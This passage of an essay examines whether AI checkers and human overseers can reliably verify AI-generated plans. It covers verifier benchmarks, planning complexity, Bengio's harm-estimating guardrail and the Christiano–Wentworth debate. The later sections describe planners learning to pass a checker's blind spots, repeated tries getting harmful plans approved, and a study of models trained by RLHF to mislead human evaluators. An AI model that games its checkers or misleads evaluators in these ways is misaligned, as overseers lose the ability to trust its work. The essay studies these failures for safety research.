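GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 63% of steps but caught only 14% of the wrong steps. GPT-5 was much more useful. Accepting only the solutions it approved would cut the share of flawed ones from 79% to about 22%. This supports Leike's hope that checking can filter out a lot of bad work, but a checker with that record couldn't be trusted with a plan whose failure would be irreversible. Newer models would probably check better, but they would also write proofs with subtler mistakes.

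The weak checkers mostly failed by approving too much. Models that were better at solving hard problems also tended to be better checkers, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some solving ability. If so, a checker can be only so much weaker than the planner, and nobody has established how much.

The experts spent an average of 90 minutes marking each solution and another 63 minutes reviewing the marks, with the official solution to hand, while Gemini took at most about 15 minutes to write one. At that rate, it would take about ten experts working in parallel to keep up with one copy of Gemini. Checking may still be easier than producing for most people, since they couldn't solve these problems at all.

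### Right answers from bad reasoning

Other studies have found models that are worse at judging work than at producing it. Peter West and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that a model can generate expert-looking work without understanding it. The models they tested could outdo people at producing text or images, but did worse than people at answering questions about such work. Those models are now old, and newer ones may have much less of this weakness.

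*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that a narrower version of this problem remained in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The models got at least 90% right when solving problems themselves, and did equally well at judging solutions whose answer and reasoning were both right or both wrong. But they did very badly at judging solutions that reached a right answer through invalid reasoning. People did better on these, judging 75% correctly, slightly below the 81% they got when solving the problems.

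The likely explanation is that a model often checks reasoning by working out the answer itself. If the answers match, it approves the solution without examining its reasoning closely enough. The models' internal activity contained some information about whether reasoning was valid, but it didn't reliably mark these solutions as invalid.

A plan can have the same defect, since it may reach its goal by harmful steps. Suppose a checker plans the van's round itself, gets the same 187 kilometres and approves the proposal. It has confirmed the distance, but it would also approve a route of that length that crosses the low bridge.

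Models that get better at planning won't necessarily get better at checking, either. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares small models trained only to produce answers with copies trained only to judge their own answers. Training a model to produce better answers did not improve its judgement as much, even on the same task, but training it to judge did improve its answers. One three-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on a set of mathematics problems after learning only to judge, six points more than the copy that had learned to answer. The result may not hold for much larger models, but it is a reason to measure a model's checking separately.

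### Models that check themselves

In studies from 2023 and 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested GPT-4 on number puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning problems such as rearranging stacks of blocks. The model did worse when it criticised its own answers and tried again, but much better when a reliable program checked them.

Answers to all these tasks can be checked quickly. To check a graph colouring, you only need to confirm that no two connected points share a colour, but GPT-4 often failed to do this. So a proof that a problem belongs to NP shows that its answers can be checked quickly, but not that a particular checker will manage it.

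Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, returned to the question with 37 models and nine sets of problems. Their measure, verifier gain, avoids the trouble with verification rates. They imagine a model producing answers until a checker approves one, and calculate

verifier gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

If a model is right half the time, and its checker approves 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the checker approves 45 right and 30 wrong. The share of correct answers rises from 50% of all answers to 60% of approved ones, a gain of ten points. A checker that approves everything produces no gain. By the same measure, GPT-5's gain on the olympiad solutions was about 57 points, and GPT-4.1's was less than four.

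Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, slightly more when the checker was another model from the same family, and most when it was from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers that they or their relatives had written. Shared blind spots could explain this, because the mistaken belief that leads a model to a wrong answer would also make that answer look right to the model and its relatives.

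Lu and colleagues suggest another reason for the small gains from self-checking. Models such as Qwen3 already check their work while solving a problem, and did so in 96% of outputs. Telling them to check again may add little because they have already corrected the mistakes they can detect.

The evidence from *Hard2Verify* is also mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs. But GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's mistakes may have been harder to find.

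Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help much. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from a small model was hardly better than a single verdict. Letting a model think for longer worked better, raising the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from 61 to 75 on a scale that rewards both approving correct steps and catching wrong ones. They argue that one careful reading works better than many hurried ones because a checker has to follow a proof in order. Shared mistakes would also produce this result, since a vote can't correct an error that all the verdicts share.

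How much checking helps also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that it helps most in mathematics and logic, where the checker can work through the answer, and less with factual questions, where a checker that doesn't know the fact often has nothing to work through. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates the advantage that comes from P and NP from the one people have when they recognise a name they couldn't recall. It also describes an aesthetic advantage, in which a model prefers a stronger model's work to its own but can't match it. Approving a plan can draw on all three, so success at checking sums is weak evidence of success at checking plans that depend on facts or taste.

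### Checking plans

A program can check some plans mechanically. PDDL, a standard planning language, describes each action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. "Put the cup in the oven", for example, needs an open oven. The program goes through the plan one action at a time, confirms that each action is possible in the state left by the previous ones, then checks whether the final state meets the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses such a program to check AI agents' plans, and finds little evidence that clever prompting or agent design makes the agents competent planners. Their success rate depends more on which model they use. So checking these plans is much easier than producing them, provided that a program does the checking and somebody has described the actions correctly.

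AI models do less well when they have to read the plan or look at the scene. In *GNNVerifier*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models tend to be misled by fluent descriptions of individual steps and to miss broken links between them. In one example, a plan makes a poster and a chart, then sends each image to the tool meant for the other. Every step sounds sensible, and a file-type check would find no error because both files are images. The researchers instead turn the plan into a graph of steps and dependencies and train a small network to spot suspicious connections. The network learns from correct plans that they damaged on purpose, so it may be worse at finding kinds of damage they didn't think of.

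Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, tested whether a model could judge if a plan was going as expected. Their system plans up to five actions at a time and writes down what it expects to see after each one, except for actions that gather information, such as going somewhere to look. If what happens doesn't match, it drops the remaining actions and plans again. In one case, a simulated household robot tried to pick up a pear that wasn't there. With the check, it noticed from the next image that it was holding nothing, whereas without the check it went on to the sofa and tried to put the pear down.

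For the household robot, the model that wrote the expectations also judged the images. When an action had failed and left the scene unchanged, the model was right in 202 of 232 cases (87%). When the action had succeeded and the model had to work out whether the change was the expected one, it was right in only 44 of 68 (65%). Because that sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 75%. In a text-only household game, a similar check was right on all 300 cases the researchers marked by hand, which suggests that the difficulty was in interpreting pictures rather than in making the comparison.

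Approving a plan is harder than either, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't undo an irreversible action, and that a strategy can be bad even if each action has its expected effect.

A checker also needs access to the relevant facts. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of judging whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. On 120 tasks, an AI judge that read the agent's record and looked at screenshots agreed with human verdicts 95 times (79%). A program that read the application's state agreed 113 times (94%). The AI judge couldn't always tell a finished task from one that only looked finished.

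*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports better results for AI checkers. In one system, an AI critic examined plans and another model revised them. At best, the critic found 90% of the problems and raised no false alarms (90% recall and 100% precision). The survey also warns that a model can justify its own unsafe plans when asked to criticise them. A separate critic is therefore preferable, perhaps one from a different model family.

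### Asking a narrower question

A checker's accuracy depends partly on the prompt. Pandit and colleagues had models find the first wrong step in a proof, either by asking for it directly or by asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first one the model rejected. Judging every step raised balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on correct and flawed proofs, from 52% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 71% to 77% for GPT-5. Some weaker models did worse on a related score with this method, perhaps because they couldn't judge the individual steps.

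A narrow question makes it harder for the checker to skip the evidence. If asked "Is this a good plan?", the checker can form a general impression, or solve the task itself and compare answers. A question such as "Does this step give the driver enough time to recharge?" directs it to particular facts.

Narrow questions can be simple enough for a program to answer. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) used programs for every check they could handle and gave an AI judge only the remaining questions, one at a time. The programs made eight of the nine corrections. The study covered only 47 runs with a small model, so it shows little about how often this would work, but program checks add almost no overhead.

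However, errors on narrow questions accumulate, since a checker that has to run 50 checks on a plan has 50 chances to make a mistake. In *OpenComputer*, the AI judge agreed with people on 92% of individual items but only 79% of whole tasks.

### Critics that help people check

If people find it hard to spot flaws but easy to confirm them, as Christiano argued, AI critics should help. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) by training models to criticise summaries. People who read the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had deliberately added to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise.

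Saunders and colleagues also distinguished three abilities: generating good answers, discriminating good answers from bad ones, and critiquing, which means explaining what is wrong in a way a person can use. A model may discriminate better than it generates, which makes it better at checking answers than producing them. But it may also discriminate better than it critiques, and so recognize a bad answer without saying why it is bad. Their measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, so a person relying on those critiques couldn't use it.

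The olympiad results suggest that such a gap still existed in 2025. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the published scores imply that it correctly identified the first error in only about 107 of them. In the other 41 or so, it would have told a person that something was wrong but pointed them to the wrong step.

Critics also invent flaws. In a later OpenAI experiment, Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than the paid human reviewers, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. This is good evidence that people and AI can check better together, at least where someone can run the code to settle a disagreement. In a debate, an opponent would also challenge the critic's claims.

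### People approving an agent's plan

The study closest to the arrangement Karnofsky proposed is *Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, CHI 2025). In it, 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

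The agent worked well when its plan was good and people took part where necessary during execution. But people readily trusted plans that only looked plausible. The participants were checking plans for ordinary tasks, which they could have written themselves, and the agent had no incentive to deceive them. Those who took part in the execution could also step in after a plan had started to go wrong, which a checker of a dangerous plan may not be able to do.

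## How much of the world a checker has to understand

The people who approved an AI agent's flight bookings already knew what booking a flight does, but someone approving a plan for a new drug or a new tax has to predict effects that nobody has seen yet. A planner's or checker's world model is whatever it uses to make such predictions, and the dispute over checking is largely about whether the checker's has to be as good as the planner's. The answer depends partly on what the checker has to show, since a claim that a plan is safe usually covers many more circumstances than a claim that it will work.

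### Thirty bridges

Suppose the delivery van's town has 30 bridges, and the council may close any of them on any day. The plan fixes the order of the 20 stops. The driver learns of a closure only when they reach the bridge, then follows the diversion signs, which may lead over another bridge. Each bridge is either open or closed, so there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations of open and closed bridges.

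To find a route that works today, the planner looks up this morning's closures and searches for an order that comes to less than 200 kilometres. The checker only has to add up 21 distances. Checking that the route gets the van home whatever closes is harder, because the claim covers every combination of closures. If somebody reports that the van runs out of charge when bridges 3, 11 and 26 are closed, the checker can confirm this with one sum and reject the route. But to approve the route, the checker has to rule out failure in every combination. With 30 bridges, this would take 34 years at one combination per second. A computer that tried a million per second would need 18 minutes, but with 60 bridges it would need about 36,500 years.

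A planner that only has to get the van home today can therefore have an easier task than a checker that has to be sure the van will always get home. Adding up 21 distances in each of a billion cases takes over 22 billion additions, about fifty times as many steps as the 1960s method needs to find today's shortest route. Something similar happens whenever a planner aims at a goal under the conditions it expects, while the checker has to consider all the others.

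The comparison is a little unfair because the planner and the checker deal with different claims. If the planner had to find a route that was safe in every case, its task would be harder still. A simple search would repeat the billion-case check for each order it considered, and there are 2.4 × 10^18 orders. So checking that a plan is safe in every case can be much easier than finding such a plan, and still be impossible in practice.

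Researchers in automated planning call a plan conformant if it reaches its goal from every possible starting situation, even though whoever carries it out doesn't know which one is real. Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, explain that conformant planning is harder than the ordinary kind because even a short plan remains hard to check. The van gives rise to four questions, which belong to different complexity classes:

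| Question | What the claim covers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Does this order work today? | One order, one case | P |
| Is there an order that works today? | Some order, one case | NP |
| Does this order work whatever closes? | One order, every case | coNP |
| Is there an order that works whatever closes? | Some order, every case | Σ₂ᵖ |

Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems of the form "there is a y such that, for every z, a quick test succeeds". Here y is an order of stops and z is a set of closures. The class contains both NP and coNP, and most theorists think it is larger than either. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* reports a result by Hudson Turner that deciding whether a conformant plan of limited length exists is, in general, one level harder than Σ₂ᵖ. This is true even of plans with a single action, so uncertainty makes the problem hard even when the plan is very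 short. With no limit on length, according to *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (2016), the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

These results are about the worst case, and real problems often have a structure that makes them easier. Palacios and Geffner found that in most of the standard test problems, checking a fairly small set of critical starting situations is enough to cover all the others. If each closure added its own detour independently of the others, the worst combination would be all 30 bridges closed, and the checker could add up the detours in a single sum. If the bridges fell into ten groups of three, with diversions interacting only inside a group, the checker could find the worst of eight cases in each group, 80 in all. But the checker would have to know that the groups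 don't interact. If a diversion in the east of the town sometimes sends vans back over a western bridge, all 80 cases could pass while some combination of closures strands the van.

### Judging a plan by its odds

Few plans would survive a demand for safety in every conceivable case, so people often ask only whether a bad outcome is unlikely enough. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, worked out how hard such questions are. Their example is building a sandcastle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. Suppose the plan is to dig twice and then build. Digging again does no harm if the moat already exists, so there is a moat with probability 3/4, and the plan succeeds with probability

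3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 7/16,

or about 44%.

The sandcastle problem involves two yes-or-no facts, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, so the beach has four possible states. The town with 30 bridges has about a billion, and a checker who wants an exact probability may have to take all of them into account. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fixed sequence of actions succeeds with more than a given probability is PP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class PP. PP consists of questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of the settings of a formula's variables make it true. It contains every problem in NP, so judging a given plan in an uncertain world is at least as hard as finding a plan of limited length in a world without chance. Finding a good plan in the uncertain world is probably harder still, because the planner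 has to search through many plans and judge each one.

Checking does not always keep this advantage. For plans with loops, such as "keep digging until there is a moat, then build", judging and finding are both PSPACE-complete, so they are equally hard by this measure. Judging can even be harder than finding when a plan leaves the order of its steps open and its value is the average over all permitted orders. When the input lists every state of the world, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is only NP-complete. The planner needs to consider only plans with a single order, because if the average over several orders is good enough, at least one of those orders must be good enough too. But judging a given plan is PP-complete, because the checker may have to average over an enormous number of orders. A sensible checker would refuse such plans and ask for a fixed order.

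A checker who doesn't need an exact answer can often do well by sampling. Given a description of the world like the one for the sandcastle, a computer can simulate a plan quickly by drawing a random number for each chance event. Ten thousand simulated runs usually give the success rate to within about a percentage point, but they would probably miss a disaster that happens once in a million runs. To be 95% confident that the disaster is at least that rare, the checker would need about three million runs without one, and even then the result would apply only to the simulated world.

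### The thirteenth-century air conditioner

The van's planner and checker both know where the bridges are, but the planner is better at searching. Yudkowsky is more worried about a planner that knows things the checker doesn't. In his list on the MIRI website, he explains that the design of an air conditioner would baffle people in the thirteenth century because it relies on laws of physics they had never heard of.

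An air conditioner compresses a vapour, which heats it, and passes it through an outdoor coil, where it gives off heat and turns into a liquid. The liquid then flows through a narrow opening into an indoor coil, where the lower pressure lets it evaporate and take heat from the room. A medieval metalworker could inspect every joint and follow every step, and he might know that a wet cloth cools as it dries. But he wouldn't know that squeezing a vapour can make it hot enough to give off heat on a summer's day, and without that fact he couldn't tell from the steps that the room would get cold.

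A gap like this can also hide harm. Early refrigerators used poisonous substances such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace them, partly because CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. Engineers understood well how CFCs cooled a room, but only in 1974 did Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that they could destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light.

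The CFC case suggests that a checker needs a different world model from a planner. To make the machine work, a planner needs detailed knowledge of one chain of causes, from the pump to the cold air. To judge whether it is safe, a checker needs less detail about that chain but some knowledge of everything else the machine might affect, including the upper atmosphere. In 1930, a checker who knew a lot about ozone but little about pumps would have been more useful than another refrigeration engineer.

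Yudkowsky used the air conditioner to make a narrower point about confining a dangerous AI and letting it talk only to its operators. People understand human minds poorly, as optical illusions and hypnosis show, so he expects that a superintelligence could influence its operators in ways they wouldn't understand even if they saw its strategy. He grants that it might be unable to beat a person at noughts and crosses. His argument is therefore much weaker for subjects that people understand thoroughly, such as a simple game, than for psychology or biology.

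The missing knowledge may also be easy to share. The metalworker could learn in a few minutes with a hand pump that air gets hot when squeezed, and with some more demonstrations he might understand the whole machine. Whether a planner could teach its checkers this way depends on how many such facts its plan relies on and whether people can test each one separately. Demonstrations would also reveal harm only if somebody thought to test for it, and nobody in 1930 had a reason to ask about ozone.

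### Checking on paper and checking by trying

The metalworker could switch the machine on, feel cold air come out, and know that it works without knowing why. A trial requires the checker only to recognise the result, not to predict anything. Many of the optimists' examples, such as phones and employees, can be tried out this way.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike says it is an important open question how much easier evaluation is than generation without feedback from the real world. For code that is too risky to run, he mentions Rice's theorem, which says that for almost any question about what a program does, no method can answer correctly for every program. This rules out a general method for finding hidden flaws by reading the code.

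Driving the van's route on Monday tests only one of the billion combinations of closures, but it could reveal problems missing from the planner's table, such as the low bridge or a school where parents block the road every afternoon. A check on paper can cover closures that have never happened, but only dangers that somebody has thought to list. The firm can do both, for instance by checking the route on paper and driving it for a month with a spare battery on board.

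A plan that could do irreversible damage can't be safely tested by trying it, and a trial can also be too short to reveal a problem. The world used CFCs for more than forty years before anyone noticed that they damage the ozone layer. Yudkowsky worries about a first failure because nobody could undo the damage. He accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker AI systems, and he thinks they would eventually solve alignment if they had unlimited attempts.

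Leike's response is partly to limit what the planner knows. He wants an AI that is good at alignment research but doesn't need to understand biology, physics or human society very well, and he suggests damaging some of its abilities as a precaution. This would reduce the risk that the AI knows something dangerous in those fields that its checkers don't. But he expected developers to start from a language model that already had this knowledge, so they would have to be sure they had removed it. An AI planning a drug or an economic policy would also need this knowledge to do its job.

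### Forecasts and simulations

Behavioural science shows how much work checking by trial can take. In *A guide to megastudies*, Duckworth and Milkman (2022) say that surprisingly little is known about which ways of changing people's behaviour work best, because most studies test one idea at a time. A megastudy is a very large field experiment that tests many ideas at once on the same population, with the same measure of success. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* describes one in which researchers assigned 61,293 members of a fitness chain to 53 programmes to encourage gym visits. The programme that offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout raised weekly visits by up to 27%.

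That is about 1,150 people per programme to test ideas that a psychologist could probably write down in an afternoon. Testing on that many people suggests that behavioural scientists don't trust their own predictions enough to pick the best programme without a trial, although it doesn't show how accurate those predictions would be. The trial was also about as safe as trials get, since the worst likely result was a programme that didn't work.

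Simulators let a checker try a plan without carrying it out. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested military plans in a two-dimensional simulation of aircraft attacking a defended target. The attackers followed each plan exactly while an opponent reacted. In one set of tests, weak plans succeeded 67% of the time when the opponent was GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, but only 4% of the time against a smaller model trained on past simulations to predict how aircraft would move. A checker who relied on GLM-5 would have approved plans that almost always failed against the trained model.

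However, the same plans succeeded only 7% of the time against a simple opponent without a trained world model, almost as low as against the trained one, so the special training wasn't essential for exposing their weaknesses. GLM-5's success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so it may have played only 15 games in each setting.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the quality of a checker's world model matters. Seven plans succeeded 71% of the time on average against an opponent with no world model. Giving the opponent a world model trained in the standard way barely changed the average (70%), and two of the plans did much better, perhaps because decoys misled the model. A model trained to focus more on the most important aircraft had about half the prediction error and lowered the average to 60%. So an inaccurate world model sometimes helps a checker no more than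 having none.

Huang and colleagues also had a language model and human experts rank seven plans on paper, then compared these rankings with the simulation's. One plan read sensibly, and the language model ranked it fourth, but it suffered severe losses in the simulation and came sixth. The experts had also placed it sixth. Their ranking differed from the simulation's only in the order of the top two plans, so people who knew the field judged these plans well without running them. (The plan that came last in the simulation ranking seems to have the highest success rate in the experiment with seven plans, so the ranking may depend heavily on how it counts losses.)

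None of this shows how the plans would fare in a real battle. A simulator contains only what its developers knew or thought to include, so it could pass a dangerous plan, just as the water tank's proof did when the pipe no longer matched the model.

### A separate system that estimates harm

If people's world models aren't good enough, another AI might supply a better one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and people could block the action if the estimate passed a threshold.

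The difficulty is that many theories of the world may fit the evidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If they average their estimates, the others may outweigh the one member who correctly foresees a disaster. If they adopt the highest estimate, it can't be below the true risk, but one very unlikely theory could then block almost anything. Their solution is to take account of how plausible each theory is. The guardrail picks the theory τ that maximises

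P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ),

where D is the data and x is the proposed action, and then uses that theory's estimate of the harm.

Suppose such a guardrail had existed in 1930 and had considered three theories about a new refrigerant, with these invented numbers:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of serious harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is harmless | 60% | 0.1% | 0.0006 |
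| It is poisonous when it leaks | 30% | 2% | 0.006 |
| It damages the atmosphere | 10% | 50% | 0.05 |

The average risk is about 5.7%, so a checker who tolerated risks of up to 10% would approve the refrigerant. The guardrail would pick the atmospheric theory, report a 50% risk and block the refrigerant.

Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true risk, provided that the true theory is among those considered, starts with a probability above zero, and generates independent observations. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. A less probable theory can then have a larger product of probability and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm. They also derive bounds for observations that aren't independent.

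With too little data, the estimate can be much too low. If the evidence had given the atmospheric theory a probability of only 0.1%, its product would have been 0.0005. The guardrail would then have chosen the poison theory and reported a 2% risk when the true risk was 50%. If the list hadn't included the atmospheric theory, no amount of data about leaks and fires would have added it.

The guardrail therefore needs a set of theories that includes the true one, data relevant to the harm, and enough computing power to estimate how probable each theory is. It doesn't need an exact definition of harm, because it can treat different readings of a rule written in ordinary language as different theories. But it has to learn what counts as harm from data, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing that data to future work.

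*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a guardrail would have to be as capable as the AI it oversees, which makes it unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted AI. It also objects that sometimes the only way to learn how harmful an action is would be to carry it out. The first objection seems strongest when there are only a few options. A guardrail that could predict the effects of five economic policies could also choose between them. But a guardrail that knew everything about the town's roads could not score 2.4 × 10^18 routes one by one, so a planner that searched well would still be useful even if it knew nothing the guardrail didn't.

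Blocking an action can also do harm. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of serious harm without a treatment and a 4% chance with it. A guardrail that blocked every action with a risk above 1% would withhold the treatment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead describes a guardrail that compares each output with abstaining. The designers name a harmful event, and the guardrail withholds an output if it would raise the log-odds of that event, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a fixed amount. The treatment lowers the log-odds by about 1, so the guardrail would allow it.

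This still depends on the designers naming the right event. A guardrail built to prevent poisoning and fires would not have caught damage to the ozone layer. According to the 2026 work, situations in which abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis, and a system that takes actions needs a cautious default to fall back on when the guardrail rejects an action. Choosing that default also takes knowledge of the world. If the van's battery is failing, for example, stopping may be safe in a lay-by but deadly on a level crossing.

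## What happens when the planner learns what the checker approves

People usually measure a checker's error rate on work with accidental flaws. The models that wrote the olympiad proofs were trying to solve the problems, and few authors who submit to NeurIPS have studied which errors their reviewers miss. Most of the evidence that checking is easier comes from such work, so it may not apply to an adversarial planner, which by intent or through training produces plans that pass the check whether or not they are safe.

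Suppose the van's dispatcher checks each route for low bridges but only knows the bridges on main roads. Of every 100 routes that would wedge the van under a bridge, 95 do so on a main road and five on a back lane, so the dispatcher catches 95%. The firm then trains the planner by rewarding it whenever the dispatcher approves a route, and the planner stops proposing routes under main-road bridges. The training has worked if the new routes avoid low bridges altogether, but if they go under the bridges on back lanes instead, the dispatcher now catches none of the bad routes. Approvals rise in both cases. The planner can learn to use the back lanes without any intent to deceive or any knowledge of bridges.

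### Three hundred tries

Suppose each variant of a harmful plan has a 1% chance of passing the check. If the planner tries 300 independent variants, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the checker were ten times as strict and passed only 0.1% of variants, the planner would need about 3,000 to have the same chance. Making a checker ten times as strict may take years of work, whereas an AI may need only more computing time to produce ten times as many variants.

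In practice, a planner's tries are not independent. Suppose there are 100 kinds of flaw, and the checker always catches 99 of them and always misses the other. A planner that picks one kind at random and submits 300 variants of it has only a 1% chance of getting one approved. But a planner that switches to a new kind after each rejection will succeed within 100 tries. Compared with a checker that misses 1% of flaws at random, this checker is therefore safer against a planner that repeats one kind of flaw, but weaker against one that learns from its rejections.

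People often cause the repeated attempts themselves. A firm that returns every rejected plan and asks for another gives the planner a new chance to pass the checker each time. The risk is low if sound plans are common. If half the submissions are sound and the checker approves half of those, along with 1% of the harmful ones, the first approved plan is harmful about 2% of the time. If only one submission in 1,000 is sound, because the task is too hard for the planner, the same checker's first approved plan is harmful about 95% of the time. Christiano advises sending back any unclear plan, and Leike advises using more computing power to make up for rejected good plans. Both approaches depend on the planner being able to produce sound plans fairly often.

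Treating a rejection as evidence against the planner helps. If people stop using a planner after its third harmful proposal, the chance that the checker approves one of the three is about 3%. But this limits only the attempts that people notice. In training, a program may score many thousands of attempts without anyone reading the failures, and a planner that can predict the checker's verdict can avoid submitting plans that would fail.

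### A flaw that could be anywhere

Wentworth and Christiano disagreed over the halting example partly because Wentworth expected someone to try to get past the check. He thinks, for example, that writing a secure program is easier than verifying that a given program is secure.

Christiano agreed about arbitrary programs, but he thought the problem arose almost entirely because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to cover everything. If a plan has 1,000 steps and the checker has time to examine only 100, it will miss a flaw in a single step nine times out of ten. But if an AI critic reads the whole plan and points to step 640, the checker has to examine only that step. Christiano therefore thought that AI critics could restore the checker's advantage.

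Wentworth counts software security as a counterexample, since nobody can easily confirm that a program has no holes. Christiano instead wanted a program with a hole that people would struggle to confirm even after being told where it was. He said that such examples would change the argument far more, and that he hadn't seen any that took significant expertise or time to recognise as a plausible attack.

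Wentworth replied that he wouldn't expect to notice such cases if they existed, because a hole that is hard to confirm is also hard to recognise as an example. Not having seen any is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so people can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. They can also ask whether anyone can produce such flaws on purpose. In software, someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in.

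Christiano seems right that the search is possible, and his last suggestion is the strongest. But that suggestion doesn't transfer well to plans that could do irreversible harm, because nobody can carry out such a plan to prove that it would cause a disaster.

Wentworth also offered juries, which he considers wildly unreliable, as indirect evidence that ordinary people can't confirm a flaw in one lawyer's case even when another lawyer points it out. Another participant noted that juries might fail for other reasons, such as the court explaining the criteria badly or jurors choosing to ignore them. Without evidence on why juries go wrong, the example doesn't establish much.

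Another participant in the discussion objected that a critic who reports one problem, waits for a fix and then reports another never shows that no problems remain. The checker therefore has to judge how likely a plan is to be safe when the critic finds nothing. Suppose one plan in ten is harmful, and the critic finds the flaw in 90% of the harmful plans and never raises a false alarm. When the critic finds nothing, the chance that the plan is harmful falls from 10% to about 1%. If the planner has learned which flaws the critic misses, and the critic now finds only 30%, that chance is about 7%. The people reading the critic's reports would see no problems listed in either case, and would probably still believe the chance was about 1%.

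Critics may also be unable to find the flaw, as with the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that it is possible to plant some flaws that no efficient checker could detect, though whoever planted one could still demonstrate it. These results don't contradict Christiano's claim about confirming flaws, but they limit how much he can rely on critics to find them.

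### Training a model on people's approval

The best-known experiment on unintended deception of human checkers is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a model on human judgements. Developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

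Wen and colleagues did this with small models on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle and was rewarded in training if the program passed two simple tests, chosen to resemble how people check code. They then asked 35 experienced readers and ten computing or engineering students to judge work the models had produced before and after the training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

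The training made people approve the work more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but hardly changed how often it was correct. People also became worse at judging it:

| Task and reward | People's error rate before → after | Wrong work that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
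| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the false approval rate on items that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on each program after the model's training, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

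They also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own model. So a test that detects deception that was trained deliberately may miss misleading answers from a model that has learned what people approve.

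Later work has considerably weakened the evidence from this experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on it and found problems in its code, which they described in 2026 in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the question task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could not tell which answers were right. The model in training saw only the opening of each passage, which did not contain enough information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. In the programming task, the setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

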